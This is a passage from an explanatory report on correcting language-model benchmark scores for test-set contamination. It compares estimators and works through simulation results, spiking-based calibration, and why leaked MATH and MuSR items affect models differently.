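- Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) gives less weight to items that probably leaked: Σ (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ).
- Imputation replaces every result with a prediction: (1/n) Σ hᵢ.
- The combined estimator keeps the result for items that look clean and uses the prediction for those that look leaked: (1/n) Σ [mᵢhᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ].

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items. The model has not seen 350 of them and gets 70% of those right. The other 150 are hard and have leaked. The model gets 90% of them right, but would have gotten 20% without the leak. The raw score is (245 + 135)/500 = 76%. Dropping the leaked items gives 70%. The true score is (245 + 30)/500 = 55%.

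Dropping items fails here because the remaining ones are easier than the benchmark as a whole. EPG has the same flaw and would put the inflation at 6 points when it is really 21. With perfect predictions, imputation and the combined estimator both recover the 55%. The next table adds a case with imperfect predictions, in which the detector gives leaked items an 80% chance of having leaked and clean items a 10% chance, and the difficulty model predicts 30% correct on the hard items instead of 20%.

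| Estimator | Perfect predictions | Imperfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| IPW | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Imputation | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Combined | 55.0% | 61.6% |

### How well the correction works

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on the Hubble models, where the clean twin provides the true score. They repeatedly drew sets of 500 items, 30% of them leaked, as in the example. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points (the root-mean-square error over 1,000 draws). In the last three columns, the leaked items had 64 or 256 copies and were all easy, all medium or all hard for the clean model.

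| Estimator | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| IPW | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator works well when heavily repeated items leak at random. When only easy items leak, it raises the error from half a point to 11 points, because the difficulty model underrates the clean model's ability on them. A developer doesn't know which pattern a real leak follows. The CodeForces data suggest that easier items may leak more often, and in that case leaving the score uncorrected works best.

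The team also tried the EPG rule on these models, using a membership detector instead of a text search. The detector typically flagged about 60% of the items when 30% had leaked. On PIQA and HellaSwag, EPG's error was larger than the raw score's whenever items leaked at random. The paper lists identical EPG errors for WinoGrande and MMLU, so one row was probably copied by mistake. Singh and colleagues used n-gram matches, so the test does not directly assess their estimates or Meta's.

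Spiking ten items is enough to calibrate the leak detector, because only two constants need fitting, while the difficulty model needs several hundred. The ten items can come from outside the benchmark. With heavily repeated leaks, a detector calibrated on Wikipedia passages reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for one calibrated on MMLU itself. At 16 copies, however, the Wikipedia version did slightly worse than no correction. Developers may be willing to try spiking. According to Wei and colleagues, the team behind the open model Apertus has already planted text in its training data to study memorisation.

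On five benchmarks, the detectors did little or no better than chance on items planted once, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.57. With 16 copies they reached 0.66 to 0.79, and with 64 or more they were almost perfect. Better detectors may not help much with single copies, since even a comparison with the clean twin reached only 0.53 to 0.60. Wei and colleagues point out that single copies also do little damage, as the raw score in their simulations was typically off by 1 to 2.4 points. But a real corpus can contain one verbatim copy of an item and dozens of reworded ones, and a detector that relies on familiar wording might pick up only the verbatim copy.

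Calibration also requires items that are certainly clean. A public test item that the developer holds back from an ordinary run may already be in the corpus, perhaps as a paraphrase, so new or private items of the same kind would be safer.

### Can verbatim spikes calibrate for paraphrases?

Wei and colleagues say that their simulation covers only exact duplicates, and suggest extending it with models trained on other forms of contamination. The present version will probably fail on paraphrases, because the detectors measure the probability a model assigns to the test item's exact wording. The calibration relies on verbatim copies raising both this probability and the chance of a correct answer. A model may learn the answer from a paraphrase while still assigning a fairly low probability to the original wording. Text-based detectors failed in a similar way on models Yao and colleagues trained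 on translated test sets.

In the 500-item example, suppose the 150 hard items leaked as paraphrases and the detector gives them the same 10% probability as clean items. With the imperfect difficulty model, the combined estimate becomes 74.2%, which removes less than 2 of the 21 points of inflation, and the developer would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing. Imputation would still give 58.0% because it doesn't use the detector, but it depends entirely on the second language model, which may have been trained on the same leaked benchmark and so underestimate how hard the items are.

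A developer could also spike the training data with paraphrases. By randomly assigning each test item to be included as an exact copy, a paraphrase, a translation or its source document, or to be left out, the developer could measure how much each form raises the score per item in that run, even for forms that no detector can recognise. To find out how many items had leaked naturally in each form, the developer would still need to search the data by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo's data.

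Spiking also leaves out practice effects. Wei and colleagues treat any benefit to items that did not leak as part of generalisation, which needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues think the same benefit makes scores misleading if it does not extend beyond the benchmark. On MuSR, nearly all the gain reached unseen items, so the two positions would lead to very different corrected scores.

### Why MATH and MuSR point in opposite directions

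How well verbatim leaks simulate reworded ones depends on what a model learns from leaked text, and the experiments conflict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models trained on leaked MATH problems gained nothing on reworded versions. The new versions kept the original numbers, so the memorised answers were still correct, but the models could not retrieve them from different wording. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR also improved performance on the other half.

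The two tests ran in opposite directions, from original to new wording for MATH and from new to original for MuSR. But training on exact copies of MuSR mysteries also helped with unseen ones, so direction cannot be the whole explanation.

Ability is a more convincing explanation. The small MATH models had almost no skill to build on, whereas Olmo 3 Instruct could already solve most of the mysteries before fine-tuning. Olmo also learned from detailed reasoning by a much stronger model. This training came in a short run at the end, while the MATH problems were scattered through pretraining.

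The benchmarks also differ. A program generated the MuSR mysteries from logic trees, so training on some of them prepares a model well for the rest. MATH covers many kinds of competition problem, and the solution to one may be no help with another.

Other results from Spiesberger and colleagues support this reading. Exact copies of MBPP tasks produced results much closer to the MATH pattern. When the team mixed the MuSR items with ordinary fine-tuning data, exact copies barely improved Olmo's performance on unseen mysteries, while semantic duplicates still helped. Even a capable model can therefore memorise exact copies without learning much that carries over to new problems, and varied wording seems to make broader learning more likely.

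Model size alone doesn't determine whether a model can answer test questions after training on paraphrases of them. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions and still failed to answer the originals, although 100 billion tokens is little training for a model of that size. The MATH result is therefore weak evidence that paraphrases in the training data of a large current model are harmless, and the MuSR result is a poor basis for predicting the effect on benchmarks with more varied items.

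A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would choose a benchmark on which the clean model scores well above zero and plant exact copies of some items and paraphrases of others in the training data. They would then test the model on both groups, in the original wording and in new wording, and on unseen items. Repeating this in pretraining and in fine-tuning, with the same solutions and several model sizes, would show whether the form of the leak or the model's ability matters more.
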